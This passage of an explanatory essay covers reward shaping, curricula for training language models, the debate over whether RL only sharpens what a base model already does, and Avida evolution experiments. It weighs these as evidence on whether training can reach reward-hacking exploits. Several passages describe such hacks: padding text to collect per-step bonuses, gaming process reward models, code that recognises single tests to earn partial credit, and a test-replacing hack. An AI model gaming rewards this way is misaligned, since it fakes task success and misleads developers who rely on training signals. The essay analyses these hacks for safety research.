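- third move: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and the sum is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). If the path ends at s₃ and the potential there is 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. A longer path from s₀ gives the same result. The added reward therefore changes every policy's total by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

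In Klassen's row, γ is 1 and the potentials from left to right are 0, 3, 6, 9 and 9. Every route from the left end to the goal gains exactly 9, however much the bicycle wanders on the way. (Subtracting 9 from all five potentials would make the goal's potential 0 without changing any of the bonuses.)

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added reward without this form changes which policies are optimal in at least one environment. They traced several well-known shaping failures to rewards of this kind. In a particular environment, though, such a reward may leave the optimal policies unchanged, as the bonus of 1 shows.

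*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that when rollouts have a limited length, the shaping potential must be zero in every state where a rollout can end, including failure states. Otherwise, an agent that ran out of time near the goal would keep the reward for having come close, and might prefer that to a riskier attempt at finishing.

For language models, this condition matters most. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the state is normally the prompt plus all the text so far. A model can't loop back to an earlier state, because its text only gets longer. But it can repeat the same kind of step and earn the bonus each time, so padding raises its total reward unless something subtracts those bonuses at the end. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes a related distinction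 between one-time and per-step bonuses. A bonus given once for a milestone can't accumulate, although it may still change which rollouts score best, while a bonus given at every step can favor longer rollouts or delay finishing.

There is some evidence that this happens with *process reward models*, networks that score each step of a model's reasoning. Yang and colleagues describe a study by Cheng and colleagues which found that adding up the step scores was a main cause of reward hacking with these models. Valuing a step by the lowest score still to come, instead of the sum, greatly reduced the problem, which makes sense because an extra plausible-looking step can raise a sum but not a minimum.

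The standard theorem also assumes that the potential stays fixed. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes using a network's prediction of how much text remains as a potential, and notes that the guarantee no longer applies directly if that network is updated along with the policy. An extension of the theorem covers changing potentials, but only if the shaping reward is structured so that its terms still cancel.

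### The same optimum, a different result

A potential that satisfies all these conditions changes every policy's average reward by the same constant, so it leaves the exact policy gradient unchanged. If the potential in the toy model rose by 1 with each completed stage and returned to 0 when the rollout ended, learning would take as long as with no stage rewards. The stage rewards that sped up learning were ones the policy kept even when it failed to complete the sequence.

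With GRPO in its usual form, which scores whole rollouts, the shaping has no effect even on individual samples. It adds the same constant to every rollout for a given prompt, and subtracting the group's average removes that constant. Methods that give each step its own credit can get less noisy estimates from it, but this doesn't make the true gradient any larger.

Potential-based shaping helps more when a learner chooses its actions by estimating how much reward each will eventually bring. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that such a learner makes the same updates whether it receives the shaping rewards or starts with the potentials added to its estimates. The shaping therefore acts as initial guesses about which states are promising. If the guesses are good, the agent heads toward the goal early on; otherwise it heads elsewhere until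 experience corrects them. The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, but a designer would have to solve the task to know those values.

A reward function with the right optimum may therefore still leave a learner far from that optimum. Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*. They took 15 simulated control tasks, such as making a cheetah-like robot run, and added a penalty for large actions so that the robots would move efficiently. Some agents trained on this combined reward from the start. Others trained on the task reward alone until they had made enough progress, then switched to the combined reward.

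Both groups ended up training on the same reward, so the same policies were optimal for both. Yet on a few tasks, including the cheetah's, agents in the first group never learned the task and got most of their reward by keeping their actions small. An untrained robot can keep the penalty low by barely moving, whereas running takes a long series of coordinated actions. The staged version did as well or better on almost every task, though both versions failed on a few.

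Freitag and colleagues also trained a mobile robot to reach a goal while keeping to a set speed and path. They scaled the rewards for these secondary aims from −1 to 1 rather than from −1 to 0, because a robot penalized at every step could learn to crash immediately to end the penalties. The bicycle had the opposite problem, since it could keep collecting bonuses by never finishing.

Turner saw this gap between the optimum and what a learner reaches as a reason to hope that learners won't reach extreme exploits. But the gap also means that proving honest work optimal wouldn't rule out reward hacking, because training may settle on a small exploit it finds first.

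### Staged rewards for language models

Developers now use intermediate rewards to train language models on tasks that take many steps. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan et al., 2026) uses ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores such as finding an object, heating it and putting it away. With ordinary GRPO, 39–47% of rollouts during training completed at least one milestone but failed the task, so they received the same zero reward as rollouts that completed none. Some actions recurred in identical situations, and at the peak, more than 40% of these got positive credit in some rollouts and negative in others, depending on what happened later.

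BEACON detects milestones from changes in the environment, such as the model picking up the right object. It rewards each milestone, gives more credit to the actions just before it, and compares each segment of a rollout only with segments from other rollouts that reached the same milestone. On tasks that need more than seven steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded 92.9% of the time when trained with BEACON, against 53.5% with GRPO. On the shortest tasks the gap was smaller, 96.8% against 76.7%.

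The result is strong evidence that staged rewards help, but it also suggests that much of the progress didn't require them. Before training, the model solved none of the long tasks with a plain prompt and 2% when prompted to reason between actions. GRPO raised this to 53.5% by rewarding only task completion. GiGPO, another method in the comparison, reached 79.5% by comparing actions taken from the same situation, without rewarding milestones. The shorter chores in the same benchmark may have prepared the model for the longer ones.

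In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) took milestones for math problems from a known solution to each one. A language model splits the solution into intermediate results, and each segment of a rollout earns reward for the new results it reaches. With this reward alone, an attempt that reached many of the results and then failed might outscore a correct solution that took another route. Fu and colleagues therefore give any rollout that reaches the right answer credit for all the results, including those it skipped.

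The segment rewards telescope, so a rollout's total reward is the number of results it holds at the end. Unlike in strict potential-based shaping, a failed rollout keeps its partial credit, so the method can change the gradient. Fu and colleagues proved that the optimal policies are the same as with reward for the final answer alone, provided that some policy always reaches the answer. Without that condition, the optimal policies can differ. Suppose a problem has five results, including the answer. One approach reaches all five half the time and none otherwise, while a safer approach always reaches the four that aren't the answer. The first approach averages a reward of 2.5 and the second earns 4, even though the second never solves the problem.

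In their theoretical analysis, as in the toy model, the penalty for length is exponential when only the answer earns reward. If the model has a 50% chance of reaching each result once it has reached the ones that result depends on, every two additional results halve the policy gradient's signal-to-noise ratio. On mathematics problems that the model almost never solved, rewarding only the answer led to no progress, while segment rewards raised the success rate when the model had more tokens to work with at test time. Some other dense rewards fail when no rollout succeeds, as the next section describes.

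A model's need for staged rewards may depend on its size. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks for language model agents, describes a study in which smaller models benefited from staged rewards and extra exploration, while larger ones learned faster with simpler dense rewards.

In both BEACON and the method of Fu and colleagues, the designers knew what success looked like and could reward steps toward it. A reward meant for honest progress can also accidentally reward steps toward an exploit. Yang and colleagues warn that each shaping term a developer adds gives the policy one more thing to exploit. For example, suppose a coding model never passes all 20 tests at once, so a developer rewards it for each test it passes. Code that recognizes one test and returns the expected answer would then earn a twentieth of the full reward, and the model could learn to cheat on the other 19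 one at a time. Under the original pass-or-fail rule, cheating on one test would have earned nothing unless the code also passed all the others.

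## Easier tasks as stepping stones in training language models

Shaping adds reward within a task. A developer can also keep a hard task's scoring unchanged and add easier tasks to the training data, either before the hard one or mixed in with it. Researchers call this a *curriculum*. Since 2025, several groups have trained language models on problems the models never solved at the start, with and without easier problems alongside. These experiments are the most direct evidence on premise 4, the claim that training reaches a distant strategy only through a chain of rewarded stepping stones, because they test whether training still succeeds when the stepping stones are removed.

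### A graph search that never earned a reward

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to find paths in star-shaped graphs, where several branches leave a central node. The prompt lists every connection and names the tip of one branch. The model can reason at length, but it earns reward only if it writes the complete path from the center to that tip. The target graphs have ten branches with ten nodes each, and the starting model never solved one. A model that picked a branch at random and followed it correctly would succeed one time in ten, so the starting model presumably couldn't follow a branch of that length without mistakes.

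Prakash and Buvanesh tried four training methods, three of which other researchers had designed to get more out of scarce rewards. The usual limit was 1,000 updates or 24 hours. All four stayed at zero:

| Method | What it adds to reward for a correct path | What happened on the target graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO | Nothing | No rollout succeeded, so every advantage was zero |
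| VinePPO | Restarts the model partway through its answer and credits steps after which it succeeds more often | No restart succeeded, so no step earned credit |
| Rewarding Progress | Gives the same kind of credit, but a second model does the restarts | The second model failed too; stronger ones gave credit, but the policy still learned nothing useful |
| Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning | Rewards at least one success among several attempts, to encourage variety | Large updates away from failed attempts made the model repeat characters; a stronger drift penalty prevented this, but success stayed at zero |

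All four methods did learn the task on graphs with three branches of three nodes, which the starting model solved about 20% of the time. Prakash and Buvanesh also trained the two methods that score individual steps for about five times as long as the others, in case they were just slow to learn.

The stronger versions of Rewarding Progress are the most informative failures, because their steps did earn credit. Prakash and Buvanesh used second models that could solve about 65% or 85% of the target graphs, and between 50% and 60% of the step scores were nonzero. The policy's answers still often degenerated into repeated characters. The researchers suspect that the second model was too different from the policy being trained. If so, rewarding a step that is useful to a capable solver doesn't create a stepping stone for a policy that can't continue from it.

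Prakash and Buvanesh succeeded when they changed the training data. They went back to plain Dr. GRPO and used smaller graphs, with five branches of five nodes each, for half the training set. The model learned to solve the smaller graphs first, and then about 85% of the target graphs. Even a model trained only on the smaller graphs solved about 65% of the target graphs.

This partly supports premise 4, since none of the four methods reached a solution without the easier graphs. But it also changes what the premise can mean, because no partial solution to a target graph ever earned useful reward. Training instead strengthened complete solutions to a different task that happened to require the same skill. Someone who looked for rewarded intermediate steps only within the target task would have found none and wrongly concluded that training couldn't reach the solution.

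### Which easy tasks help

Two other sets of easy graphs did not help. When either set made up half the data, the average training reward leveled off near 0.5, the average for solving every easy graph and no hard ones.

When the easy graphs had two branches of five nodes, the model learned to try two branches and then commit to an answer, which works only if there are just two branches. Two of ten branches would still contain the right tip a fifth of the time, so the model was probably also losing its way on the longer branches. When the easy graphs had five branches of two nodes, the model could read the answer straight from the list of connections, and it never learned to back out of a wrong branch. Solving the target graphs requires following a long branch accurately, returning to the center and trying the next one, as many times as necessary. Of the three easy sets, only the graphs with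 five branches of five nodes require this whole routine.

Because of saturation, a task with such a shortcut can be easy, closely related to the target and still useless as a stepping stone.

Prakash and Buvanesh also mixed all four kinds of graph in equal shares, and the model learned to solve every kind. The unhelpful graphs did no lasting harm, so the researchers did not have to identify the helpful ones beforehand. This makes it easier for a developer to teach a model a hard task, but a developer who trains on a broad mixture of tasks could also supply a stepping stone toward an unwanted behavior without knowing it. The experiment covers only one model and one puzzle, however, and the method requires a model that can sometimes solve the easier graphs at the start.

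A model rewarded for each part of a strategy in separate tasks may not learn to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on two separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed both.

*Select and Improve* (2026) suggests that a model has to practice combining skills. The researchers trained a model on problems with three to five linked parts, where each answer feeds into the next part. Reinforcement learning brought large gains if the model's earlier supervised training had included some two-part problems, but no gains otherwise, even though the model could handle each part on its own. *Composition-RL* (2026) fits this pattern, since adding two-part problems to reinforcement learning raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from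 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), practice on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but practicing those skills separately was not always enough for the combined tasks.

Other results are more favorable to recombination. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models learned expressions that split the calculation evenly before long, lopsided ones, and then handled more numbers and new shapes of expression. *Select and Improve* also acknowledges a conflict with an earlier study, in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had.

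Rewarding the parts of an exploit separately would probably not be enough for a model to learn the whole exploit if it had never combined such parts. But it could practice combining steps on other tasks, even ones with fewer steps, because a model that has learned to chain two steps can often learn to chain five.

### Two theorems about mixed difficulty

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) proved in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* that easy examples can determine whether a model learns. Their puzzle has two separate chains of n points each. The prompt lists every link and gives a starting point, and the model must name the last point on the same chain. The model writes one point at a time and stops when it writes the end of either chain. The reward depends only on the last point it writes.

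A policy that wanders at random finishes on the correct chain about half the time, so it often earns reward. But on long chains, the reward barely depends on the quality of the steps. Suppose the policy jumps to a random point on either chain on 20% of its steps. It gets through three steps without a jump 51% of the time, but through 50 steps only about once in 70,000 rollouts. After a jump, the policy has about an even chance of finishing on the correct chain, so good steps before the jump earn no more reward on average than bad ones.

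Ran-Milo and colleagues proved two results about this puzzle:

- Suppose a fixed share of the training examples start within a fixed number of steps of the end. Policy gradient then learns to move forward one point at a time, and the time it needs grows as n². The resulting policy works from every starting point, including those that never occurred in training.
- Suppose instead that every example starts at least some fixed fraction of n away from the end. The policy then barely changes, even after a training time that grows exponentially with n.

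More exactly, the second theorem is that the probabilities of all possible rollouts stay within a total distance ε of their starting values until time ε²e^(κn), where κ is a positive constant that doesn't depend on n. If κ were 0.5, adding 14 points to each chain would multiply this time by about a thousand.

Huang and colleagues studied how large the steps in difficulty can be. They took the small transformer described earlier, which has to follow a sequence of instructions, and trained it on several sequence lengths, each about R times the one before. They mixed the lengths in equal shares, without any schedule.

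The network has to attend to the right instruction at each step, which means giving it a higher score than the others. In longer sequences, more instructions compete for attention. If the right instruction scores 4 higher than each of the others, it receives 93% of the attention in a sequence of five instructions, 80% in a sequence of fifteen and 53% in a sequence of fifty. Training on sequences of any length can widen this gap in scores, because all lengths share the same attention parameters.

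The push from sequences of length L is proportional to Δᴸ(1 − Δ), where Δ is roughly the chance of getting one step right at that length. This has the same form as pᵏ(1 − p), the gradient in the toy model. When the next length is only two or three times longer, the network begins to earn reward on it while still making mistakes on the shorter one, so both lengths push the lead up. When the next length is much longer, the network nearly perfects the shorter one while it is still guessing on the longer one. The factor 1 − Δ for the shorter length is then tiny, so its push is weak, and almost nothing else raises the lead.

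Huang and colleagues proved that with large gaps, progress stalls for a long time after the network masters one length, then rises rapidly on the next. If C is the longest sequence that the network is guaranteed to learn on its own and d is the number of states, the plateau grows as d to the power C − 1. Small gaps shorten it by a factor of at least d to the power C²/(C + R). For d = 100, C = 4 and R = 2, this factor is about 200,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Even the long plateau eventually ends, because the shorter sequences keep improving the attention a little. A large gap therefore delays progress in this model, whereas having no short examples in the chain puzzle blocks it for an exponentially long time.

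The proofs by Ran-Milo and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues both use very simple networks with one layer and train only the attention. Ran-Milo and colleagues also make the layer linear, use exact gradients and assume that the model starts out slightly more likely to move forward than backward. In both proofs, a harder example requires more repetitions of the same step. The theorems don't cover hard tasks that also require a skill the easy tasks don't, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

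The effect nevertheless appears in ordinary language models. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to multiply numbers, rewarding only the exact product. When the model trained only on three-digit numbers, or only on four-digit numbers, its accuracy passed 90% within 100 updates. With only five-digit numbers, accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 updates. When the training problems included every size from three to nine digits, the model learned the sizes one after another and made some progress even on the largest. When they included only three, six and nine digits, accuracy on nine-digit problems stayed at zero. A larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, learned six-digit multiplication without any easier problems, so whether a model needs a given stepping stone depends on what it can do at the start.

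Ran-Milo and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of arithmetic equations, where difficulty depends on how much reasoning the answer requires. They tested every version on problems of level 15:

| Training problems | Accuracy at level 15 |
|---|---|
| Level 15 only | 52.9% |
| Levels 1 to 15, mixed | 96.2% |
| Levels 1 to 10, mixed | 91.6% |

Most strikingly, the model in the last row did better on level 15 without practicing it than the first model did by practicing only level 15. Very easy problems alone were not enough, as with the graphs. But the first model's 52.9% is far from zero, while the theorem predicts almost no learning in the corresponding case. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that easier tasks help than that a model needs them.

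### Chains of coding problems

The results for realistic programming tasks are weaker. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a large language model hard coding problems and had it write a medium and an easy version of each. In one example, the easy problem asks for the angle between two compass bearings, the medium problem asks for the smallest sector that covers a list of bearings, and the hard problem asks for that sector at every node of a map. The team built 1,012 of these three-problem chains, for a total of 3,036 problems.

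The comparison set had the same mix of easy, medium and hard problems as the chains, but its problems were unrelated. This isolates the effect of relatedness, whereas a comparison with hard problems alone would mix it with the effect of including easier problems. Qwen3-8B-Base solved more of the medium and hard training problems when they came in chains. The gains on separate coding and mathematics benchmarks were small. They were clearest when training moved abruptly from one difficulty to the next, and less consistent when the difficulties overlapped.

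The unrelated problems were a demanding comparison because they covered a wider range of topics and some probably taught overlapping skills. Unlike the target graphs, the hard problems were ones the model could sometimes solve from the start. Training on them alone was slower and gave worse coding results, but it did not stall. Easier versions of a task mainly save time when the policy already earns occasional reward.

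Sancaktar and colleagues also found that when training used equal shares of each difficulty, improvement on the easy problems dominated and performance on harder ones suffered. Training on medium problems alone worked as well as or better than training on easy ones, and moving from medium problems to easier ones gave more balanced results than the usual easy-to-hard order. The equal mixture that worked on the graph puzzle therefore may not work as well on other tasks. Easy tasks can prepare a model for harder ones, but training on them can also make its behavior less varied before it learns to solve the harder ones.

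### Sharpening or new ability

Some researchers doubt that this kind of training takes language models beyond their starting abilities. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning using *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version.

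In one training run by Yue and colleagues, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) gradually fell. On a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly everything the trained model could, and it gave high probability to the trained model's answers. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mostly *sharpens* the base model, making solutions it already sometimes finds more frequent and rarer ones less so. By contrast, supervised training on a stronger model's solutions increased the number of problems a model could solve when given many attempts.

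Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k when k is large, so the researchers read the reasoning behind some of the rare successes. The base model had produced at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 grade-school problems that it seldom solved. Some later results agree with theirs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a very small test in which reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of a 14-billion-parameter model by 2.1 points, but the base model was ahead at pass@64.

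If training could only sharpen what the base model already does, premise 4 would matter little, since no chain of stepping stones would lead to a new strategy. Training couldn't produce exploits that the base model never produces. Sharpening can still be dangerous, though. In the Qwen experiment, the base model already produced the test-replacing hack, and training only had to make it frequent.

The graph experiments already count against such a strict limit, and Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) provide a programming example in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They took a 2010 puzzle game about sorting robots and turned it into a new programming language, so that no model could have seen solutions during pretraining. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each. Training that rewarded the model only for passing every test case produced no progress. Rewarding it for each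 test case passed produced some early progress, but this leveled off after about 100 updates with almost no complete solutions.

Sun and colleagues then used the partial rewards only as a warm-up and switched to rewarding complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 updates, then rose abruptly, and the model eventually solved the whole test set. Each update used 768 rollouts, so even a success rate of 0.1% would have given about half of the updates at least one success to reinforce. The warm-up mattered because it moved the policy from no successes to a few. Training clearly went far beyond what the base model did in 128 attempts, but the result also fits premise 4, because it depended on a rewarded intermediate stage.

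In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a curriculum to train a model on competition mathematics. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 answers per training problem to find the limit of what the model could solve. A stronger model then wrote solutions to about 20 problems near that limit. They trained the first model on these solutions, then with GRPO on problems selected for their difficulty.

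Across five models, the number of test problems unsolved in 256 attempts fell from 538 to 350. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the base models had not, so they must have failed to solve 38 that the base models had solved.

Most of the improvement that Cai and colleagues report is probably real, although some problems will change category by luck. A problem that a model solves on average once in 500 attempts has about a 60% chance of going unsolved in any batch of 256. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) found this effect with a smaller model in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*. They had set aside 218 problems because at least one training run recorded no reward for them, but the model solved 116 of these at least once in a later test of 128 attempts. Luck alone should move about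 as many problems in one direction as in the other, whereas Cai and colleagues saw 226 move one way and 38 the other.

Cai and colleagues compare the full method with the base model and with ordinary reinforcement learning, so their main results can't separate the effect of the curriculum from that of the stronger model's solutions. Using those solutions is a form of the supervised training that Yue and colleagues had already found to expand a model's abilities. The result is therefore better evidence that a little outside help can make it possible to train on hard problems than that reinforcement learning can do so alone.

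Results also differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. On one competition with 30 problems, ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum did. On another, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered a Llama model's pass@256 from 53.3% to 36.7%. Sharpening is therefore a common but not inevitable result of this training.

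The best reconciliation comes from *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), which controlled what its models learned before reinforcement learning. Training raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the new tasks were difficult but not yet out of reach. Both sides' results largely fit this rule. The Qwen2.5 models in the study by Cai and colleagues already had a pass@256 of about 95% on one standard benchmark that Yue and colleagues used, so they had little left to gain. On problems far beyond its reach, a model has no successes to learn from. Training can go further when easier tasks, partial rewards or outside solutions give the model something to learn from between these extremes.

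The two sides could still disagree about whether the result is a new ability or a new use of old ones, and pass@k can't distinguish the two. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that modest fine-tuning toward a sharper version of a model's own distribution can raise pass@k, and interprets this as uncovering ability that was already there. The disagreement matters little for the optimistic argument, which depends on whether training can make an exploit frequent. An exploit built entirely from old abilities is just as harmful.

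How improbable the strategy was at the start matters more, and the language model experiments let us estimate that only loosely. In the study by Sun and colleagues, none of 12,800 attempts succeeded, so the average starting success rate was probably below one in 4,000. It could still have been millions of times higher than the five-move exploit's rate of one in ten billion.

In a small enough network, researchers can calculate how far a strategy is from the starting point. Huang and colleagues trained such a network on sequences of 5, 15 and 45 instructions together, and what it learned at each length helped it learn the next. At the start, the network had no preference among the 45 instructions in a long sequence, so its chance of choosing correctly at every step was at most about one in 10⁷⁴. The coverage theorem doesn't rule out its later progress on these long sequences, because the network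 learned nearly all of the answer from the shorter ones.

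## Evolution experiments with and without rewarded intermediates

The language models in the last section began with abilities from pretraining that nobody had fully measured, so it is hard to tell exactly what the easier tasks added. Evolution experiments with self-replicating computer programs avoid this problem because the researcher writes the first program by hand, decides what to reward, repeats the experiment many times and records every mutation. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used such programs to test whether a complex ability can evolve when none of the simpler ones is rewarded.

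### Nine functions and their rewards

Their software, Avida, holds a population of 3,600 short programs, or "digital organisms", that copy themselves. Each program is a string of instructions from a set of 26. Copying errors can change, delete or add an instruction in the offspring. The first program averaged 0.225 mutations per copy. Each new program replaces a neighbor or its own parent, so programs that copy themselves faster become more common.

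The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 handled copying and 35 were filler. It could do nothing except copy itself. But a program earned extra processing time, and so ran faster, if it read numbers from its environment and output the correct result of a logic function. The only logic instruction is NAND, which returns 0 where both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. A program has to build every other function out of NANDs, and the reward doubles with each one that the function requires:

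| Fewest NANDs required | Functions | Running speed multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | NOT, NAND | 2 |
| 2 | AND, OR-NOT | 4 |
| 3 | OR, AND-NOT | 8 |
| 4 | NOR, XOR | 16 |
| 5 | EQU | 32 |

EQU ("equals") returns 1 wherever its two inputs agree and 0 wherever they differ, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. It is the hardest of the nine because it takes five NANDs, plus instructions that move the numbers to the right places at the right times. The shortest program that Lenski and colleagues could write for it has 19 instructions. The inputs are 32 digits long, and an answer with one wrong digit gets no reward.

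No single mutation of the ancestor produces even the simplest function, and the shortest route to EQU that the researchers identified takes 16 mutations. EQU is therefore a distant strategy for this ancestor, and the eight simpler functions are possible stepping stones. Each is rewarded as a task in its own right, not as partial credit for EQU, so the experiment is more like training on easier tasks than like reward shaping.

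### Removing the rewards

Lenski and colleagues changed which functions earned reward and counted the populations that evolved EQU:

| Functions that earned reward | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 124 of 360 (34%) |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the last row tested about 21.5 million different programs each, on average, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions were rewarded, so a lack of attempts doesn't explain their failure. They tested more because their programs stayed shorter and reproduced faster. One of these populations therefore tried more variants than the total number of rollouts in all 325 LeetCode training runs that Deng and colleagues collected.

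The 50 failures are very strong evidence that rewarded stepping stones were necessary for evolving EQU within this budget, and premise 4 of the optimistic argument only requires them to be necessary within a stated budget. The failures don't prove that EQU was impossible without the other rewards. If 5% of such populations eventually evolved it, there would be about a one in 13 chance of seeing no successes among 50.

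The middle row covers every way of leaving out one or two of the eight simpler functions, with ten populations for each. In each of the 36 cases, at least one population evolved EQU, so no single function or pair was necessary. The overall success rate was lower than with all nine rewards, though chance could explain the difference. In the first row's populations, the immediate parents of the first EQU performers could carry out between four and eight of the simpler functions, and each function was missing from at least one parent.

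The experiment didn't test any number of rewarded simpler functions between zero and six, so it doesn't show how many are enough. But it makes premise 5, the claim that rewarded stepping stones are usually absent on the way to extreme exploits, harder to establish. If there are many routes to an exploit, finding that one obvious step earns no reward is only weak evidence that the other routes lack rewarded steps. A developer who removes the reward for one step may also make the exploit only somewhat less likely.

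Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had biased the experiment by choosing a hard function that a program can build from easier, rewarded ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires this condition, and that EQU never evolved without it. O'Neill (2003), in *Digital Evolution*, quotes a more general doubt from the biologist Francisco Ayala: "Computers can give you only what you put in." The choice of functions doesn't weaken the test of whether the rewards were necessary, which compares populations with and without them. But because the functions were chosen this way, the experiment can't show how common such helpful sets of rewards are elsewhere.

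### One lineage, step by step

Avida keeps a complete record of ancestry, so Lenski and colleagues could follow one successful population mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at the 111th step, where a step is a generation in which the offspring differed from its parent. Of the 111 steps, 45 raised fitness (the expected rate of reproduction), 48 had no effect and 18 lowered it. Only 13 of the beneficial steps added a function that the parent lacked. The other 32 must have made copying more efficient.

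Most of the harmful steps, fifteen in all, reduced fitness by less than 3%. They may have spread only because a beneficial mutation soon followed in the same program, an effect biologists call *hitchhiking*. Two others cut fitness by more than half. One interfered with copying, and the next mutation fixed the problem. The other, at step 110, destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND. Only two programs ever had this version of the genome, but the next mutation in their line produced EQU.

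To test whether this was a coincidence, the researchers took the first program that performed EQU and undid the mutation from step 110. The program could no longer perform EQU, so the next mutation had worked only because of the one at step 110, even though that one had more than halved fitness.

The final mutation also depended on much older parts. The first EQU program had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them destroyed its ability to perform EQU. Twenty-two of those 35 were also necessary for simpler functions. Someone who tracked only EQU would have seen no progress for 110 steps and then a sudden success, much as in the long plateaus of the toy model.

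The other successful populations took between 51 and 721 steps. In five of the 23 populations, the mutation just before EQU was harmful, and in three of those five, undoing it destroyed EQU. The mutation that completed EQU would have lowered fitness in 20 of the 23 populations if EQU had earned no reward, often because it broke a simpler function.

Evolving EQU therefore required some rewarded intermediates, but no particular one, and many of the steps between them brought no reward. Lenski put it similarly to O'Neill, saying that the environment has to favor "some (but not all) transitional forms". The Avida results contradict premise 4 if it means that every step must be rewarded, but not if it means only that rewards must come often enough along the way.

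### Harmful and neutral steps

Undoing a mutation in a finished program shows that the program depends on it, but the population might have reached EQU by another route without it. Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013), in *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones in adaptive evolution*, tested this by evolving populations in which harmful mutations could not occur. These populations ended up significantly less fit than ordinary ones.

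In the method described in *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations* (Covert, 2010), the software runs each mutated program separately before it enters the population and compares its fitness with its parent's. If the mutation is harmful, the software either undoes it or draws new mutations until it finds an acceptable one. Because undoing mutations lowers the effective mutation rate and replacing them produces more lethal mutations, Covert tried five variants. The populations in all five ended with lower typical fitness than the ordinary populations.

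Every variant still included at least one population that matched the best ordinary one. Populations could therefore reach high fitness without harmful steps, but they did so less often.

Harmful mutations rarely turned out to be useful. In 50 ordinary populations, Covert counted 22,263 mutations on the lines of descent leading to the most common final programs. Of these, 1,746 were harmful when they appeared, and 626 of those reduced fitness by more than 1%. Later changes made 106 of the 626 beneficial, and 36 of the 106 were still present at the end. To test whether a mutation had been a necessary stepping stone, Covert restarted evolution from programs with and without it. Covert later reported that only 11 of the 36 were necessary for their populations to keep evolving, but that without them evolution stalled, possibly for very long periods.

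Neutral mutations seem to matter even more when harmful ones aren't available. Removing neutral mutations alone reduced fitness in most variants, and populations partly made up for the loss by using a larger number of harmful ones. In one variant, 424 harmful mutations later became beneficial, four times as many as in the ordinary populations. When Covert removed both kinds, the populations barely adapted.

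All nine functions still earned their usual rewards in that last experiment, but every step between them now had to raise fitness. Rewarded intermediates were therefore not enough when steps that didn't raise fitness were unavailable. This weakens the optimist's claim that a strategy is out of reach unless every step toward it increases reward, but it also means that a list of rewarded intermediates doesn't show that training can get from one to the next.

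Covert, Lenski and colleagues found that the benefit of harmful steps shrank or disappeared when they raised or lowered the mutation rate substantially. If mutations are rare, selection usually removes a harmful one before a second mutation can make it useful.

Cowperthwaite, Bull and Meyers (2006) found similar reversals outside Avida, in a simulation of evolving RNA molecules described in *From Bad to Good*. Initially harmful mutations accumulated almost as fast as beneficial ones without holding back progress, partly because many became beneficial as they spread.

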